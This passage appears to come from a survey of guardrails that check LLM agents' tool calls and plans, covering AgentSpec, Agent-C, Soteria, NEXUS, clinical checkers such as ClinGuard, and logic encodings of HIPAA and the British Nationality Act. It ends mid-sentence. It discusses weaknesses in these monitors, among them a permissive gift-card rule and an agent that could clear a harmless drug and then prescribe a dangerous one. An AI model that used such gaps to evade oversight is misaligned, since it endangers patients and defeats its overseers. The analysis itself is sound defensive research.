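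People wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence of how well such rules catch hazards that a rule writer has not anticipated. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code, though OpenAI has since released much newer models. Given a vague requirement not to pour liquids with unsafe results, o1 banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. The paper does not name the models that the agents used.

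### Agent-C: rules about the order of calls

Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, developed, has terms for order in the rule language itself. The clinic could require the agent to look up a patient's potassium before renewing the drug:

```
before(
  renew_prescription(patient=p1), True,
  f:get_potassium(patient=p2),
  p1 == p2 && output(f) != "no result"
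)
```

For every renewal, the trace must contain an earlier potassium lookup that returned a result for the same patient. `True` means the rule applies to all renewals. Other terms require a later call, a sequence of calls, or a condition on every call to a tool. The language can express the order of events but not the time between them, so checking the clinic's 12-month limit on the potassium result would require a separate fact from the laboratory system.

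The check works as follows:

1. The model generates a tool call, and Agent-C extracts the tool's name and arguments.
2. Agent-C fetches any facts that the rules need from the tools' own data.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates both the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
4. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, looks for a way to continue the trace that satisfies the rules.
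5. If Z3 finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

If Z3 runs out of time without an answer, Agent-C discards the call too, so an unresolved check never counts as approval.

Step 4 treats rules as safety properties are treated, with Agent-C refusing a call only when no continuation of the run could comply with them. A rule that every opened file must later be closed therefore never stops the agent from opening a file. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C records that the run ended in error. The proof that complete runs comply covers only runs that end normally, so it does not guarantee that the agent will carry out duties such as closing the file.

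Agent-C can discard part of a call and let the model continue from there if the model's internal probabilities are available. Commercial providers generally do not supply these probabilities, so Agent-C must request the whole call again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Regenerating only part of a call, rather than all of it, raised the share of retail tasks completed from 37% to 42% and reduced the amount of generated text by 40%.

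They tested the system on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. With two commercial models, the results were:

| Model and setting | Tasks without a policy violation, before → after adding Agent-C | Tasks also completed correctly, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
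| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The gains in completed tasks are small but consistent. The customer pursued a forbidden goal in 17 further retail tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful actions in 5 of them without Agent-C and in none with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to both models, and these may violate the policies less often without a checker.

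Agent-C takes noticeably longer to run than AgentSpec's predicates. With Qwen3-32B, it took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task, compared with 333 seconds for an unrestricted agent. With the same model, Agent-C completed 53% of retail tasks and AgentSpec completed 37%, although Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems. AgentSpec was slightly ahead on airline tasks, at 39% against 36%.

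A perfect compliance score still depends on the formulas. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The published rule has this condition:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The second line accepts any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The tool may check this separately, but the proof concerns only the rule as written, so it would hold either way.

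Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' data during the check, which a clinic cannot take for granted.

### Soteria: verifying the plan before the first step

If an agent learns of a rule only when the gate blocks an action, it may already have taken steps it cannot undo. To avoid this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that has the agent write a plan and verifies the plan before any tool runs.

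The verification needs a contract for each tool. A contract's precondition states what must be true of the input, and its postcondition states what the tool guarantees about the output. The renewal tool might require a supply of 1 to 90 days and guarantee that it returns a prescription number. Rules about the trace come on top of these contracts. One such rule could require the length of a renewal to come from the patient's existing prescription:

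∀*c* : Renew. ∃*c*′ : Get-Prescription. *c*′.result ⇝ *c*.days_supply ∧ *c*′.patient = *c*.patient

For every renewal *c*, there must be a lookup *c*′ for the same patient whose result supplied the number of days. The arrow ⇝ shows where a value came from, so the rule can catch an agent that invented the number. The rule does not require the two values to be equal, so a plan that looked up 90 days and doubled it would pass unless another rule or the tool's precondition set a limit.

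A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the written policy, and people then correct them clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks in the study and produced between 24 and 41 rules.

The plan is a flowchart whose conditions determine which branch the agent follows. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The agent's plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking and cancels it if no more than 24 have passed. The airline's policy also requires a check that the customer has not flown any part of the trip, but the plan omits this check. Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, finds the path that leads to a cancellation without it. Soteria rejects the plan and reports to the planner which rule it violates.

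Dafny also checks that every call meets its tool's precondition and that no branch leads to a dead end. The planner has a fixed number of attempts to correct its plan, eight in the experiments. If no version of the plan passes completely, the agent continues with the best version. A separate monitor checks each call as the agent makes it, because the agent can also depart from a verified plan.

Planning ahead lets Soteria handle some duties that a gate alone cannot enforce. One benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and a plan fails verification if any successful path omits this step. The agent could still abandon the plan after writing the file and never read it back.

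He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Two again simulate airline and retail customer service, and the third, Toolathlon, involves long tasks with files and documents. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed without a violation, first with no guardrail and then with Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
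| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% → 62% | 34% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

Soteria had no violations in any condition. The study defines a violation as a breach of the same contracts and rules that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should always score zero.

The authors conclude that agents can be made safer without becoming less useful, but the Toolathlon results support this less clearly. Counting all completed tasks, including those with violations, Opus 4.6 finished 30% without a guardrail and 19% with Soteria, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 16% to 9%. Newer versions of Opus and Gemini Flash are now available, so the absolute success rates may be out of date.

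A further experiment on the airline tasks separated the effects of Soteria's parts. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan led to 13 violations. Adding verification reduced them to 10, and only the monitor brought them to zero. With Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding numbers were 27, 24 and zero. Most of the protection therefore came from checking each call as the agent made it.

The plans are expensive in conversations because the agent writes a new one each time the customer replies. With Soteria, airline and retail tasks cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as they did with no guardrail. Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, cost less with Soteria for all four models, partly because the agents wasted fewer steps.

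Verification also assumes that the tools behave as their contracts specify. If a result breaks a postcondition, Soteria aborts the task, but the tool has already run by then, so a faulty renewal may be in the record.

### NEXUS: rules combined with a learned risk score

The designs described so far depend on rules that either hold or fail. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical estimate of risk to help choose a verdict. Its four verdicts are the same as those of the clinic's gate, except that it escalates to the user.

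The agent submits a list of steps, each with its tool, arguments, required permissions and estimated cost. Labels on each step show whether it is irreversible or involves sensitive data. Nine deterministic rules then look for problems such as missing permissions or overspending, and a separate component searches the arguments for items such as passwords and suspicious web addresses. Every problem receives a severity. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, also estimates from nine features of the plan how likely it is to be unsafe. NEXUS then applies the first line that matches:

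| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical problems | Block |
| One critical problem and a risk score of at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical problem and a lower risk score | Ask the user |
| Any problem of high severity | Ask the user |
| Any problem of medium severity | Return for revision |
| No such problem, but a risk score of at least 0.70 | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Allow |

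The third line would be unsuitable for a legal prohibition. If an attempt to renew a controlled drug counted as one critical problem, a low risk score would replace the block with a question to the user. The score also uses no medical information. Its features include the number of steps, their cost and whether any of them deletes data, so renewing a dangerous drug in a few low-cost steps could easily get a low risk score.

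On 128 artificial test plans, NEXUS chose the correct one of the four verdicts 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the rules alone. It separated safe from unsafe plans as well as the rules did, and both had an F1 score of 0.949. F1 combines the share of flagged plans that are unsafe with the share of unsafe plans that the system flags, and a perfect score is 1. The learned score therefore improved the choice of verdict without detecting more unsafe plans.

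It raised F1 only slightly, from 0.849 to 0.861, on R-Judge, an outside benchmark of agent behaviour. On AgentHarm, both versions scored 0.591, because harmful and harmless requests there often use the same tools and differ only in the user's purpose.

NEXUS takes a median of 0.2 milliseconds per plan, far less than a language model needs to produce one. The artificial plans came from nine templates, so the test plans resembled the training plans. The sizes given for the training, validation and test sets add up to 491, but the dataset is reported to have 428 plans. No live agent produced these plans, so the main result does not depend on a particular model, but it also does not show how an agent would respond to the verdicts. Hossain and colleagues leave tests on naturally occurring agent traces to future work.

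### Choosing between the designs

The main differences are as follows.

| Design | What it remembers | What its rules can express | When it decides | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar and OPA | Nothing between requests | Conditions on the request and the facts supplied with it | At each request | Not measured in these studies |
| AgentSpec | The run so far, if a predicate reads it | Anything a programmer can write as a true-or-false function | Before an action, after a change or at the end | 1–3 ms to evaluate predicates |
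| Agent-C | Every call and its output | Order of calls, and conditions on tools' data | As the model generates the call | Tasks 44% longer with Qwen3-32B |
| Soteria | Every call and the plan ahead | Order, origin of values and required later steps | Before the first step and again at each call | 1.7–6.7 times the price in conversations |
| NEXUS | The plan, and a record of the session | Fixed types of risk with graded severity | Before the plan runs | 0.2 ms per plan |
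| Policies on paths | The path, and a record shared between agents | Any deterministic function of these | Before each action | No experiments |

A stateless engine is enough for the clinic's six renewal predicates, because each concerns the request or the current records, and the host can look up the facts before calling the engine. Enforcing a rule that the agent must read a patient's record before writing to it takes some memory, but one stored fact per patient would be enough. Agent-C's solver becomes more useful as the number of ordering rules grows, since programmers can easily make mistakes when they track many conditions by hand. Soteria's extra planning is worth considering for longer tasks in which one step creates a duty to perform another.

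All of these designs depend on correct facts. Cedar and OPA accept whatever the host puts in the request, and an AgentSpec predicate is only as reliable as the Python function and the data behind it. Agent-C gets facts through functions that the tools' developers supply. In NEXUS, the rule about irreversible actions relies on the label attached to each step, so a developer who labels a tool wrongly can disable the protection without changing the rule.

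The evidence for the designs also comes mostly from their own developers. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). They considered monitoring during execution the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They rated AgentSpec as having a moderate risk of bias, a category for studies with clear methods but selected benchmarks, few domains and no independent replication. They gave the evidence their lowest certainty rating for seven of the nine main claims they examined across the field. None of the experiments on AgentSpec, Agent-C, Soteria or NEXUS described here used clinical tasks, so their error rates cannot be applied to a prescribing agent.

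## Checking systems designed for clinical actions

Four recent designs check an AI agent's clinical actions before they are carried out. ClinGuard, developed at Duke University, has working code that its developers tested on artificial patients and past hospital records. A system of signed statements for prescribing exists as a proof of concept. The other two, one for tracking overdue duties and one for building guidelines into an agent's plan, have not been implemented. The papers describing these designs report no use in live care and claim no clinical benefit.

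### ClinGuard: a nursing-home referral through five gates

Wu and colleagues designed ClinGuard for coordination work such as referrals and discharge arrangements. In their main example, a hospital patient is due to move to a skilled nursing facility, and the agent proposes sending a packet of documents to possible facilities.

ClinGuard takes its frozen snapshot of the patient's data and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data change. The proposal then passes through five gates in order:

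1. **Scope and privacy:** May this agent take this kind of action and use these data?
2. **Evidence:** Does every claim in the proposal point to a source?
3. **Pathway and policy:** Are the prerequisites for this step in place, and does any rule prohibit it?
4. **Completeness:** Does the proposal contain everything needed to carry it out, without contradicting itself?
5. **Risk and accountability:** How risky is the step, who is responsible for it, and who must sign?

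The referral fails at the third gate because hospital policy requires a preadmission screening form before the packet goes out, and the form is missing. The verdict is *return for revision*, with an instruction to attach the form and resubmit the proposal. ClinGuard also drafts a task for staff to complete the form. It does not run the last two gates, because the sequence stops at the first failure. If the step had been prohibited, ClinGuard would have blocked it and escalated it to a named person. Even a packet that passed all five gates would need a case manager's approval, because the hospital's settings require human confirmation for this task.

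ClinGuard stores the verdict with the hash of the snapshot, the version of each rule and the options the agent considered. In the example, these options include the facility closest to the family, which the agent rejected because nobody had verified what care it could provide. Each log entry contains the hash of the previous one, so if someone later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could still replace it or delete its most recent entries, so Wu and colleagues require the hospital to publish the latest hash to an outside witness at intervals.

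The rules have version numbers too. Before a rule can block anything, it must pass three sets of test cases: those it must catch, those it must let through and those it must leave undecided. Staff then test each change to a rule on stored transactions. If the new version would allow something that the old one blocked, a named person must approve the change.

### A measurable stand-in for "haemodynamic instability"

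A policy might forbid an agent to arrange the transfer of a patient who is haemodynamically unstable, meaning that the patient's circulation may be failing. Wu and colleagues replace the open term with measurements and count a patient as unstable if any of these is true:

- Mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, has been below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes.
- The patient is receiving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.
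- The most recent blood lactate is at least 4 mmol/L. Lactate can rise when tissues receive too little oxygen.

The vasopressor condition includes patients whose pressure is normal only because of the drug. The definition still uses sharp cutoffs where a clinician would not. For example, a pressure of 60 for ten minutes does not count on its own. The definition also sets no limit on the age of the "most recent" lactate, which could be several days old.

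The definition returns "unknown" and sends the case to the attending doctor if the pressure is missing and there are no vasopressor data. This condition is too narrow. A patient might have no pressure readings and no lactate result, but a medication record that shows that no vasopressor was given. None of the three signs of instability would then be true, and the condition for "unknown" would not be met, so a program that followed the definition literally would treat the patient as stable. The result should be "unknown", because in three-valued logic an "or" is false only if every part is known to be false. The definition is only an example, but a test case whose correct result is "unknown" would have exposed the fault.

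When the measurements are missing, ClinGuard can use a separate program to read the clinical notes. This program labels the patient stable, unstable or unknown and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. ClinGuard treats any label with a confidence below 0.9 as unknown, which leads to revision or escalation.

The 0.9 cutoff is a starting value that Wu and colleagues have not calibrated on a hospital's data, and a program that reports 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time. Their calibration procedure runs the system without executing any actions until it has a few hundred transactions for each pathway and unit. Clinicians who did not write the pathway then judge a sample of these transactions, concentrated near the cutoff. If the clinicians disagree with one another, Wu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the rule is underspecified.

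### What the tests of ClinGuard measured

Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the agent and kept a fixed set of 200 proposals for artificial patients and 100 based on MIMIC-IV, a collection of past hospital records. They inserted five kinds of fault into each proposal and counted a fault as caught only if the expected check flagged the altered proposal but not the original.

| Inserted fault | Caught, artificial patients | Caught, past hospital records |
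|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 56.5% | 37% |
| Invented policy identifier | 99% | 100% |
| Step taken before its preconditions were met | 100% | 100% |
| Outdated snapshot of the patient's data | 100% | 100% |
| Partly finished work reported as complete | 100% | 100% |

The figures for missing prerequisites are hard to interpret because neither set of records contains the screening form, so the check also flagged the unaltered proposals. Still, the inserted fault made the verdict stricter in over 90% of cases, changing it from a return for revision to a block.

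Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the gates' requirements, so the high scores show that the checks work as programmed but do not measure what share of naturally occurring errors ClinGuard would catch.

The tests also do not show how often ClinGuard would block good referrals. In a separate load test, it blocked or escalated all 674 transactions, partly because forms, insurance records and contact details were missing. The agent usually corrected some violations over an average of 2.5 rounds of revision, but no transaction was approved.

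Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The checks and record-keeping took about a tenth of a second in transactions that lasted about 25 seconds, and nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the language model.

ClinGuard cannot yet write approved actions into a commercial hospital record, and vendors often restrict such access. Wu and colleagues have built rules only for nursing-home placement. They plan a trial at Duke in which hospital units switch from usual care to ClinGuard at randomly assigned times. Each unit would first run it silently, then require human approval for every outgoing action. The main outcomes are the time to complete a placement and the amount of rework. Three of the five authors are inventors on a pending patent application covering the methods.

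### Signed statements for a prescription

ClinGuard gathers the facts for its verdicts within one institution's system. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that independent sources vouch for such facts. This is modeled on how institutions already treat doctors. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires evidence from separate authorities.

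An agent that wants to prescribe such a drug would proceed as follows:

1. The agent declares the action to a central hub, which returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the statements it requires.
2. The agent contacts the health record system, a drug-interaction checker and the register of licences to prescribe controlled drugs. Each signs its answer with a private key that the agent does not have. The signature covers the answer, the source, the request's identifier and an expiry time.
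3. The hub checks that the signatures are valid, that all statements belong to this request, that none has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub evaluates a Cedar policy on the signed facts. If the policy permits the prescription, the hub issues it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

The example policy requires a cleared interaction check, a valid licence, authority for that class of controlled drug and a patient aged at least 18. For a patient transferred from elsewhere, it also requires a signed receipt showing that earlier medical records were released, though not that anyone read them.

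A valid signature proves that the holder of the source's key produced this answer for this request and that nobody has altered it since. The agent therefore cannot invent a clearance or reuse one from another request. The signed answer can still be wrong. If the patient's record omits a drug from another hospital, the interaction checker may find no conflict in the incomplete list and sign that result. Anyone who steals the checker's key can also sign false answers.

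The example also doesn't reliably link the identifier to the prescription. The interaction checker's signed answer contains neither the patient's name nor the drug's, so the checker needs a reliable way to learn what the identifier stands for. If the agent supplied this information, it could ask about a harmless drug and use the clearance for a dangerous one. To prevent this, the checker could include the patient, drug and dose in its signed answer for the hub to compare with the prescription.

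Salfeld-Nebgen has published the code but reports no experiments. The design also does not block a properly documented prescription that an agent requests for the wrong reason.

### A service that watches for overdue duties

Signed statements are useful only when an agent proposes something. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) covers agents that look after a patient for weeks, during which the patient can be harmed when nobody carries out a duty. A gate alone cannot enforce such duties, so Liu and Liu add a service outside the agent that keeps monitoring when the agent does nothing.

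Their example is a patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding if the dose is too high. The patient needs regular blood tests but is travelling when one is due. The agent reschedules the test, continues the approved dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range and closes its outreach task. Each action may comply with the clinic's protocol. But if the outreach task held the only reminder, nobody may notice when the patient misses the new test.

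The proposed service keeps a ledger of duties, each with a deadline and a responsible person. Closing the outreach task does not end the duty to test. That duty ends only when a result for the right patient has arrived and someone has documented a review of it and arranged any follow-up, or when an authorised person cancels the duty and records a reason. A clinician can pass the duty to a colleague only if the colleague accepts it.

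The clinic also sets a buffer before each deadline. Suppose the test is due on Friday and the buffer is three days. If nobody has confirmed a test and review by Tuesday, the service automatically restricts the agent. The agent may still contact the patient and make recommendations, but it may not postpone the test again or change the dose. The patient keeps taking the drug as prescribed. The service alerts the anticoagulation clinic, and if nobody there accepts responsibility, it tries a backup, even if someone has acknowledged the alert.

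"Recoverability" means whether people can still correct the patient's care. Liu and Liu divide the remaining opportunity to do so into three parts: the patient's physical reserve, the time and staff available, and the quality of the information. A good score on one part must not compensate for a critical deficit in another. For example, a patient who is easy to reach and has had a recent medication review may still be bleeding.

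The framework is conceptual, and no study has established suitable buffers or shown that these indicators predict trouble better than ordinary measures of how ill a patient is. Liu and Liu also expect practical problems, including too many alerts and clinicians who approve requests out of habit. They propose interrupting agents at random and measuring how quickly and accurately a clinician can take over, which would test one of the framework's central assumptions.

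### Compiling guidelines into the agent's plan

*From Guardrails to Compilers*, a paper by Zheng, Chua and colleagues for a workshop at the 2026 VLDB database conference, proposes applying the rules before the agent has a plan. The runtime, the software in which the agent operates, would compile each request, translating it and the current rules into a series of steps with checks before, during and after them. In Soteria, by contrast, the agent writes the plan and a separate program verifies it.

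In their example, a cancer team asks which drug treatments would suit a patient with metastatic colorectal cancer. The tumour has an activating mutation in a gene called KRAS, which rules out the drug cetuximab. The compiled plan has four steps:

1. Fetch the genetic result and the medication list, within the limits of what the agent may see.
2. Have a language model draft possible treatments.
3. Compare each draft with a list of forbidden combinations of mutation and drug class. If cetuximab appears, replace the recommendation with a logged warning.
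4. Save the records, rules and model outputs in a file for a clinician to sign.

Besides checking for contraindications from guidelines, the runtime would check that medical codes are correct, that every claim has a traceable source and that the treatment fits the patient's history, such as poor kidney function or a refusal of blood transfusion. It would also enforce data-access agreements between hospitals. Because it checks the whole plan, it could reject a forbidden combination of data even if each request would be allowed on its own.

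Zheng and colleagues distinguish hard rules from soft norms. A clinician may depart from a soft norm by recording and signing a reason, but the runtime should block a violation of a hard rule. Their own example does not quite follow this, since a hard contraindication triggers a warning. A warning may be enough while the agent only gives advice, but if the agent could order the drug, the runtime would need to block the order.

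They have not implemented the runtime. They suggest starting with one type of rule, one boundary between institutions and one signed file, and measuring the costs and the errors caught in a real tumour board or intensive care unit.

### Stale data, conflicting rules and emergencies

The designs differ most in how they handle situations that a simple rule does not anticipate.

| | ClinGuard | Signed statements | Recoverability-centred governance | Constraint-first runtime |
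|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale or missing data | Rejects an outdated snapshot; returns or escalates if facts are missing | Rejects expired or missing statements | Keeps the duty open and may restrict the agent | Ties an order to the latest laboratory result |
| Conflicting rules | Sends conflicting clauses to reviewers before release | Leaves the order of priority to the policy's writer | Sends ambiguous findings to a clinician | Separates hard rules from soft norms |
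| Emergency | Sends unexpected cases to a person | Has no special route | Starts the usual urgent-care pathway at once | Lets a clinician override soft norms |
| Owner of the rules | A named owner for each rule | The organisation using the hub | The health system and its clinical leads | Shared packages, with each institution choosing a version |

Data can be stale because they changed after the agent read them or because they were already old. ClinGuard's hash detects the first problem, when a proposal rests on a superseded snapshot, but it misses the second, because a potassium result from last year still has a valid hash. An expiry time has the same weakness. The record system could sign a statement that expires five minutes later but contains a year-old result. Every design therefore also needs an explicit age limit in the rule, like the 12 months in the clinic's potassium predicate.

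The data may change again while a proposal awaits human approval. Gerlach and Fischer (2026), in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, address this with a prototype gateway that connects agents to simulated patient monitors and ventilators. The gateway ties each proposal to a data snapshot, a policy version and an expiry time, and repeats the checks when someone approves it. If the data have changed or the proposal has expired, the checks fail and the approver cannot override them. The gateway never operates a device, so this approach has not been shown to be safe with a real ventilator. The gateway also does not judge the treatment. A proposal to set a patient's oxygen to 45% passes the range check because it is between the limits of 21% and 100%, even if 45% is wrong for that patient.

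Sources can conflict as well as rules. If two sources in Salfeld-Nebgen's system supply the same field, the hub labels each value with its source so that neither overwrites the other, but the policy must still specify which one counts. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes an untested architecture for combining clinical AI tools. It would send disagreements between tools to reconciliation or review instead of averaging them. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) sets a fixed priority, so an agent planning a discharge cannot override one responsible for medication safety while a clinical risk is unresolved. A fixed priority is quick and easy to audit, but somebody has to foresee the conflict in advance.

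In an emergency, blocking an action can cause harm. ClinGuard authorises nothing if it cannot verify its rules or write to its log, so the hospital needs staff who can take over during an outage. Its emergency switch stops the agent but does not speed up care. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* describes a rule-based substitute that takes over if an agent fails, though changes to the health record still require a clinician's digital signature. Liu and Liu's urgent-care route has the advantage that it does not depend on renewed approval for the agent. None of the four main designs has been tested for whether staff can treat a patient in time when the check blocks an action or fails.

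### Who maintains the rules

ClinGuard assigns each rule an owner, but Wu and colleagues point out that the software cannot provide the staff to review it. Without review, an old rule can stay active after practice has changed. Zheng and colleagues propose shared guideline packages, which would save each hospital from writing its own rules. But a hospital that fixes its package at one version will keep enforcing that version until somebody replaces it.

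Rules also need adjusting to local data. Wu and colleagues would begin each new installation by checking which prerequisites the hospital's records can show. In their own test, a rule requiring the screening form stopped every referral in records that had no place for the form. Liu and Liu would have developers document what each version of a model can do, and have health systems decide when an agent must hand over to a person. That decision depends on how quickly local staff can respond, so a hospital with a clinician always on call could reasonably set a shorter buffer than a rural clinic.

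## Turning statutes and regulations into testable rules

Before a gate can enforce a statute, someone has to translate it into predicates. Computer scientists have tried this on real laws since at least the 1980s. Their work on British citizenship law and American medical privacy law shows most clearly how much a program can decide and how much it must leave to people.

### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

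In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) estimated in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that the whole Act would take about 500 rules. They ran only about 150 of them, on how a person acquires citizenship, because their microcomputer could not hold more.

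The Act's first section makes a child born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
citizen_from(X, Date) if
    born_in_uk(X) and born_on(X, Date)
    and Date is 1 January 1983 or later
    and parent(Z, X)
    and (citizen(Z, Date) or settled_in_uk(Z, Date))
```

The program works backwards from the question. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it tries to establish each condition in turn and asks the user for any fact it lacks, such as who his father is. It can then list the rules that led to its answer.

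Later sections of the Act repeatedly required changes to earlier rules. One section makes a man the father only of his legitimate children, and another lets children become legitimate when their parents marry. Whether someone is a parent can therefore depend on the date, so Sergot and colleagues had to change every rule that mentioned parents. They found that the difficulty of such a change depended largely on whether they had happened to choose suitable predicates at the start.

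The Act also contains open terms such as "good character". The program treated these conditions as met and attached them to its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". A gate could use the same technique to show a reviewer what remains to be decided, but it should escalate the case instead of treating the condition as met.

The researchers tested the program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people. They did not measure how often it agreed with officials or courts, so the experiment shows that the translation is feasible but not whether it is accurate.

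### Eighty-four clauses of the HIPAA Privacy Rule

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, governs when organisations such as hospitals and insurers may disclose health information. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) encodes the rule's requirements for transmitting information as 84 clauses, of which 58 permit disclosures, 7 deny them and 19 are exceptions. It also encodes GLBA, a US law on financial privacy. The full version, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (2010), is about 120 pages long, including the legal text and explanations.

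Under their encoding, a disclosure is lawful if it meets the conditions of at least one permitting clause and of every denying clause:

lawful = (φ⁺₁ ∨ φ⁺₂ ∨ …) ∧ (φ⁻₁ ∧ φ⁻₂ ∧ …)

Here φ⁺ stands for the conditions of a permitting clause and φ⁻ for those of a denying clause. The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

DeYoung and colleagues estimated that software could enforce 17 of the 84 clauses with no human effort per disclosure. Another 30 would need a little help from a trained non-expert, and the remaining 37 would take significant work by medical or legal experts.

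In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) found 881 individual conditions in the same encoding, counting each use of a predicate separately.

| Who or what can decide the condition | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A program, from existing records | 303 | 34% |
| A program, after changes such as standard message formats | 402 | 46% |
| A person | 176 | 20% |

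With those changes, a program could decide every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. It could decide none of the conditions in six others.

The two studies share authors and an encoding, so they do not confirm each other independently. Their figures also describe the legal text without accounting for how often a hospital uses each clause, which could range from never to thousands of times a day. Garg and colleagues had no data on this.

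Under the Privacy Rule, a gate needs to find only one applicable permission among the 58 before it checks the denying clauses. To show that no permission applies, it would have to decide all 58, including those that depend on someone's judgment. If all the permissions it can decide fail, the gate should therefore escalate the disclosure, since one of the others may still cover it.

Garg and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that shortens such escalations. It fills in every condition that can be decided from the records, simplifies the formula and returns only what is left. A reviewer might then see one question, such as whether a particular purpose counts as treatment. They designed the algorithm to audit past actions. It can work alone before each action only if the policy contains no conditions that require judgment and no future duties, and the log of past events is complete.

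### Permissions, duties, prohibitions and exceptions

Deontic logic is the logic of what someone must, may or must not do. It writes O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that" and F for "it is forbidden that". If *a* is an action and ¬ means "not", the basic forms are:

| Kind of rule | Formula | Example from HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | O *a* | Answer a patient's request for their own records within the time limit |
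| Prohibition | F *a* = O ¬*a* | Do not disclose psychotherapy notes without the patient's authorisation |
| Permission | P *a* = ¬O ¬*a* | Disclose health information for treatment |

A permission requires nothing of the hospital, which may decline to send a record even if the law would allow it.

The formula for permission treats everything not forbidden as permitted. DeYoung and colleagues found that GLBA works this way, whereas HIPAA forbids any disclosure that it does not expressly permit. The policy engine Cedar has the same default as HIPAA, denying a request unless a rule permits it.

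Legal rules also yield to exceptions, which defeasible logic represents with rules that hold only until a stronger one applies. For a disclosure *x*:

- *r*₁: treatment(*x*) ⇒ permitted(*x*)
- *r*₂: psychotherapy_notes(*x*) ⇒ ¬permitted(*x*)
- *r*₃: authorised(*x*) ⇒ permitted(*x*)
- *r*₃ > *r*₂ > *r*₁

The arrow ⇒ means "normally implies", and > shows which rule takes priority. The treatment rule normally permits the disclosure, the rule on psychotherapy notes overrides it, and the patient's authorisation overrides the rule on notes. The real clause has further exceptions, such as when the person who wrote the notes uses them for treatment. A programmer can add these without rewriting the first rule, just as legislators often put an exception in a later paragraph.

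A missing fact can stop an exception from applying, just as it can stop one of Cedar's `forbid` rules. Sergot and colleagues handled most exceptions by "negation as failure", which treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. Under that approach, a scanned document with no label would not count as psychotherapy notes, so *r*₁ would permit its disclosure.

Sometimes a statute requires a missing fact to be assumed. The Nationality Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If the parents are later found and neither qualified, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the Act for this situation. A gate can also revise its conclusion when new facts arrive, but it cannot retrieve a record the agent has already sent.

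### A worked example: sending a record to another clinician

Suppose a hospital's agent proposes to send a patient's discharge summary to a cardiologist at another practice. Section 164.506(c)(2) of the Privacy Rule permits disclosures for a health care provider's treatment activities. A simplified version of the formula that DeYoung and colleagues give is:

permitted = covered(sender) ∧ treats(recipient, patient) ∧ health_information(content) ∧ for_treatment(purpose)

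"Covered" means that HIPAA applies to the sender. A separate duty, in section 164.502(b), requires reasonable efforts to limit a disclosure to the "minimum necessary" for its purpose. That section exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment. Leaving out the other exemptions, the duty becomes:

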